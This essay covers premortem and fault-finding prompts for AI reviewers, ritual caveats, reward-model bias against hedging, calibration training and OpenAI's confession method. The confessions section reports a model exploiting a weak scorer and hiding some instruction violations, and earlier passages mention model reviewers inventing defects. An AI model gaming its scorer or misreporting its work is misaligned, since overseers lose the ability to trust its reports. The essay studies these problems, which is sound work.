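A fault-finding prompt asks for defects without claiming that there are any serious ones, whereas a premortem prompt tells the model that the work has already failed and asks why. In *Forecast Pre-Mortem*, the developer lyndonkl has an agent assume that a forecast proved wrong and work backward to the causes. lyndonkl recommends this when confidence is above 80% or below 20%. A premortem skill by vishalsachdev has the agent announce "It's 6 months from now", declare that the plan has failed, list specific causes and send a separate agent to investigate each one.

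These are recipes, and a search of research papers and the web in October 2026 found no experiment that tested a premortem prompt on a language model. It also found no repeat of Kaddour and colleagues' experiment on newer models.

Their results do suggest what a premortem might do. The reviewer of the login patch found problems, called them minor and kept its confidence at 85%. A premortem would rule out that conclusion, because minor concerns don't explain a failure, and the reviewer might have kept reading until it found the real cause. But a reviewer would also have to explain the failure of a correct patch, and it could do so by inventing requirements and boundary errors, as model reviewers already do. A premortem would probably lower confidence more than a fault-finding prompt does, on both good and bad work.

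In code, a reviewer can limit this by checking the imagined causes. If one of them is that the output function drops a field, a second agent can read the function to see whether it does, as in vishalsachdev's recipe. People who imagine the failure of a year-long project can't check most of their reasons until the year is over.

A fair trial would give the same patches to a plain reviewer, a fault-finding reviewer and a premortem reviewer, allow each the same number of steps, and compare how much their confidence falls on patches that pass sound tests and on patches that fail them. Judging by the p-values that Kaddour and colleagues reported, it would need about 270 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Claude's, and about 440 for one like Gemini's.

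## When stated doubts carry no information

A reviewer returns doubts along with its estimate whatever prompt it gets, and a busy reader may look only at the doubts. A model could attach a careful-sounding doubt such as "There may be edge cases this change doesn't handle" to every patch it reviews. The sentence would then be a ritual caveat, a stated doubt that appears about equally often on good and bad work and changes no decision.

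### Three tests for a doubt

The quickest test is to ask whether the doubt would fit any other job. The line about edge cases would fit almost any patch, but the field missing from the Open Library search results is specific to that patch, and a programmer can check it in minutes. A reader can apply this test to the first report she gets, but it can mislead her, because an invented boundary error sounds as specific as a real one. A vague doubt can also be useful, for example if a mechanic says "I don't like the sound of that" about one car in twenty and most of those cars break down within a month.

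The second test is whether the doubt is more common on bad work. Checking this requires a record of outcomes. Suppose an agent finishes 2,000 jobs and 65% of them fail, the failure rate recorded for GPT-5.2-Codex in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. The reviewer adds a general caveat to 90% of the failures and 88% of the successes. It also names a specific fault in 60% of the failures and 15% of the successes.

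| What the reviewer wrote | Failed jobs | Successful jobs | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General caveat | 1,170 | 616 | 65.5% |
| No general caveat | 130 | 84 | 60.7% |
| Specific fault | 780 | 105 | 88.1% |
| No specific fault | 520 | 595 | 46.6% |

A reader who knew nothing about a job would put its chance of failure at 65%. The general caveat moves that by half a point and the specific fault moves it by 23. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

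odds of failure after the doubt = odds before × (share of failures with the doubt / share of successes with it).

The odds of failure start at 65 to 35, or 1.86. A caveat appears on 90% of failures and 88% of successes, so it multiplies those odds by only 1.02. A named fault appears on 60% of failures and 15% of successes, so it multiplies them by 4. A doubt that appears on nine failures in ten therefore carries almost no information if it appears about as often on successes. A manager with time to recheck 885 jobs would catch about 575 failures by picking at random, 580 by picking among the jobs with caveats, and 780 by picking the jobs with a named fault.

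Jobs in which the reviewer names no fault still fail 47% of the time, because the reviewer missed 40% of the failures.

A short record is enough to recognise a doubt that is as useful as the specific fault. About 30 jobs with known outcomes would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 60% and 15%, while detecting the gap between 90% and 88% would take more than 8,000.

The third test is whether the confidence figure or the decision changes with the doubt. The reviewer who dismissed the login patch's problems as minor fails this test, because its list didn't help anyone who acted on its estimate. But a change in the figure isn't enough, since GPT's confidence fell by nearly the same amount on good and bad patches. A doubt is worth acting on only if it also passes the second test.

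One way to pass the third test is to tie the doubt to an action in advance. Matsnev has an agent report two figures at every step, its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request. If a user types "find me a shirt" without giving a colour or size, the second figure should be high even if the agent has no trouble using the shop. When the second figure reaches a set threshold, the program makes the agent ask the user a question instead of acting.

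Matsnev tested this on simulated shopping and household chores, after making half of the tasks vague. He scored the questions by F1, counting a question about a vague request as a hit. On the chores, the average F1 across five models was 73% higher than with a single confidence figure, and 36% higher than with a version that also let the agent see its earlier figures. On the shopping tasks, the method scored highest with all five models.

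However, an agent that asked for clarification on every task would get an F1 of 0.67, because it would catch every vague request and be right half the time. Its questions would be as uninformative as a caveat on every report. A relative gain of 73% doesn't show that an agent did better than one that always asks, so the number of unnecessary questions matters as much as the F1.

### Premortems held for show

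Klein intended the premortem to let doubters speak while the plan could still change. A firm can hold one, read out every list and file the minutes without achieving this. If the board approved the project last week, everyone in the room knows the exercise is a formality.

Klein, who invented the premortem, came to think that investors were misusing it. In 2019 he wrote a manuscript, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street*, with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, two former investors who have also taught finance. *Problems with Premortems* cites it as unpublished. *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, the Capital Allocators page for a podcast episode with all three men, describes the manuscript as a detailed look at how to run a premortem properly. Without published data, the manuscript is evidence of Klein's opinion, not of how often firms misuse premortems or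 what the misuse costs them.

Repetition can also turn the exercise into a ritual, though less obviously. The Journal of Accountancy describes the premortems that John Huston, manager of Ohio TechAngel Funds, holds before his teams invest in a company. He says the exercise makes them think of risks they wouldn't normally consider, but some causes of failure have come up repeatedly.

Suppose one of these causes, running out of cash, appears on the list for every start-up the fund looks at. It can't help the fund choose between them, but the fund could still use it to set a rule, such as investing only in companies with eighteen months of cash. After that, the item belongs on a standing checklist, and the premortem should focus on causes specific to the company being considered.

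Huston also says that premortems have added "an extra level of certainty" to the fund's decisions, which is odd for an exercise meant to reduce overconfidence. The added certainty would be justified if his teams investigated the causes they listed and ruled them out. If it comes just from holding the meeting, it looks more like the illusion of control that Jørgensen suspected in his software developers.

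American companies list the risks to their business in their annual reports, sometimes only to protect themselves from lawsuits over risks they left out. The safest list is therefore a long one, whatever state the business is in. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific these lists were by counting names, places, dates and amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific lists, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risk. The companies chose how to write their reports, so something else about them might explain the difference, but the study suggests that the first test picks out doubts that readers find informative.

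An employee may list risks in a premortem for the same reason the company's lawyers would, to avoid being blamed for them later. A firm can check for this by keeping the lists. If plans didn't change after the meetings, or the lists for failed projects look the same as those for successful ones, the premortems were for show. *Problems with Premortems* found that participants were no more likely to act after the exercise, even though they had no colleagues to impress.

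### A caveat on every report

It is sensible for readers to ignore a ritual caveat. Suppose a recheck costs $60 and a missed failure costs $100, so rechecking is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 60%. In the example above, the chance is above 60% with or without the general caveat, so the manager does best to recheck all 2,000 jobs, for $120,000. With the specific faults, she can recheck only the 885 jobs that have one and accept 520 missed failures, for a total of $105,100. The general caveat could affect her decision only if a recheck cost between 60.7% and 65.5% as much as a missed failure.

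Readers who learn to skip caveats may also skip the specific faults listed among them. Doctors face a similar problem because software interrupts them with warnings and reminders all day. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined clinic records in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, and also less likely as more of the reminders were repeats. A reminder to offer a test differs from a reviewer's doubt, and visits with many reminders may have been harder in other ways. But a model that adds five generic worries to each real one gives readers the same reason to skip the whole list.

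Hedges can help readers who notice them. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional search engine that used a language model. When its answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. The gain seems to have come from people accepting fewer wrong answers, so an assistant that is right 95% of the time and hedges everything would mostly put people off right answers. The participants were also new to the system, so the experiment can't show how they would respond after seeing the same hedge hundreds of times.

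### Whether a model's hedges match its uncertainty

Researchers can check whether a model's hedges match its uncertainty by asking it the same question many times. A model that contradicts itself is measurably uncertain and should hedge each answer, while one that always gives the same answer should state it plainly. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested many models this way in *MetaFaith* and found that their hedges largely failed to match their uncertainty. Ordinary prompting improved the match only marginally, but a prompt that drew on research into how people monitor their own thinking improved it by up to 61%.

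A model's hedges can match how consistently it answers and still miss some of its mistakes, because a model can be consistently wrong. If it answers Sydney every time someone asks for the capital of Australia, it should state Sydney without a hedge to score well. Hedges that follow consistency will flag only the answers that vary.

Stated confidence figures are no more informative than words when nobody has trained the model to produce them. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. Before further training, the model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.54. After ordinary training on the task, the AUROC was 0.50, which is chance. Yet the average probability that the trained model gave to the tokens of its answer had an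 AUROC of 0.72. The token probabilities therefore carried information about correctness that the stated confidence lacked, as they did in the small models that state near-maximum confidence on almost everything.

### How training removes hedges

Ordinary training for reasoning gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues point out that this treats a lucky guess like a confident right answer, and "I don't know" like a mistake. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Hedging an answer earns nothing extra. They cite several studies from 2025 that found reasoning models were worse calibrated or less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions.

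Another part of training discourages hedges more directly. Developers collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models score answers that express uncertainty. They took questions in general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning and worded each answer two ways, as "The answer is…" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…".

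A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. The table gives simple averages over the four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Prefers a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one | Prefers a hedged right answer to a plain wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer has a hedge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
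| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

All five models preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, except that AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on one set of questions with plausible wrong options. On average, hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models at the time, preferred a hedged right answer to a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time on the mathematics questions. The older DeBERTa model had the smallest penalty, but it was also poor at recognising right answers, so it had less accuracy to lose.

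The penalty for hedging depended little on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the plain version of the right answer 100% of the time when it could tell right answers from wrong ones and 99.7% when it couldn't. Training a language model on its scores would reward dropping hedges everywhere, including where they were informative.

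Fein and colleagues removed much of the bias by subtracting the direction that represents hedging from a reward model's internal activity before it scored an answer. They calculated that direction as the difference between the model's average activity on hedged answers and on plain ones. The penalty for hedging a right answer fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, and average accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed at 70.1%. On average, each reward model then scored plain answers higher where it had been right and hedged ones higher where it had been wrong, as it must if hedges are to be informative. On the mathematics questions, though, Skywork-Qwen-8B still scored the plain answer higher 60.8% of the time when it had been wrong.

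Subtracting too much can destroy information. In another test, the researchers attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and measured how strongly a reward model's preferred label correlated with correctness. After the full correction, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

The study covers a single hedging phrase on questions with known answers, and Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model on these scores to see whether its hedges disappeared. Their results on length suggest that such training could also add caveats, since generic caveats are an easy way to make an answer longer. DeBERTa chose a right answer over a wrong one 49.5% of the time when the right answer was concise and 83.7% when it was nearly three times as long. Newer reward models had the opposite bias, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's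 accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2% when the right answer was long. Whether a model ends its reports with a list of worries may therefore depend partly on which reward model its developers used.

### Training a model to state its confidence

If training can remove informative doubts, it might also produce them. Damani and colleagues changed the reward. The model still gets a point for a right answer, but it also states a confidence q between 0 and 1 and loses the squared error of that figure:

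reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when the model states its true chance of being right, so stating that chance gives the highest expected score. The first term grows with p, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also raises the expected score. With a 60% chance, a model scores 0.36 on average by stating 60% and 0.20 by claiming certainty. Without the point for a right answer, the model could only lose the squared error, and its best strategy would be to give an answer certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods which rewarded only calibration allowed this.

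They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of the two-paragraph questions, after removing one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of them. They also tried prompting alone, giving the model with ordinary training the same instruction to analyse its uncertainty before stating a figure. The last column averages the results on six other sets of questions, which cover trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

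| Model | Right answers | ECE | ECE on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, prompt to analyse uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Calibration reward, no written analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Calibration reward, written analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Prompting reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, and training reduced it to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. After the new training, the written analysis cut the remaining error by two-thirds, a larger benefit than the table's last two rows might suggest. A model can evidently learn to write doubts that inform its confidence figure, though most of the improvement came without them.

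A model could have a low calibration error while stating the same confidence for every answer, like the reviewer who said 30% for every job. Here the stated confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69, up from 0.50 with ordinary training. The gain is moderate, since stating 62% for every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.24 and the trained model got 0.21, a skill score of about 0.11. On the other questions the AUROC was 0.68, so the model's ability to rank its answers carried over better than its calibration did.

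The training questions also suit the method, because a missing paragraph gives the model a visible reason for doubt. The model can learn to lower its stated confidence whenever it can't find a paragraph it needs. A bug in a long program gives no such sign. When the researchers trained the model on mathematics, where nothing was missing, its AUROC was 0.67, while a separate classifier trained to judge the answers reached 0.78. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model was still overconfident and sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

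These results come from one model with seven billion parameters. The prompt that failed was for a general analysis of uncertainty, a fairly different task from searching a finished patch for defects, and Damani and colleagues don't report the prompt's effect on AUROC. Their comparison suggests that training works much better than prompting for a small model's answers, but it doesn't show that fault-finding prompts are useless for Claude or Gemini.

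### Training a model to confess

Researchers can reward a confidence figure only when they can mark the answer right or wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for cases where they can't. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a report when a system message asks for one. In the report, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the trained model loses no reward by admitting that it took a shortcut.

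One example is a letter that had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model printed "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, but the counts were wrong. Its confession listed the requirement as unmet and gave the first sentence as an example. The confession passes the first test easily because it applies only to the instructions for this letter.

In tests OpenAI designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases on average. The share of violations it hid or missed depends on how often it broke instructions, and would be about 9% if it did so in half of the cases and 22% if it did so in a fifth. The 4.4% figure also leaves out false alarms, where a model confesses to something it didn't do. Without the false alarm rate, a reader can't work out how much a confession should change her mind.

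OpenAI also tested whether the model would learn to game its confessions, using a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. During training, the model learned to write answers that exploited the weak scorer, and the true quality of those answers fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy a scorer.

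The third part of the report is the most likely to become an empty routine. The scorer rewards coverage of uncertainties, so a model could raise its score by listing every possible doubt, whether its answer is good or bad. OpenAI's post gives no figures on whether models listed more uncertainties for answers that broke an instruction.

OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, with limited computation and data, and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. For self-assessment, the more serious limit is that some violations went unreported, almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. A model can confess to printing a false word count because it knows, in some sense, that it didn't count, but it can't confess to leaving out a field that it never noticed was missing. A reviewer can find such a fault only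 by going back to the code.
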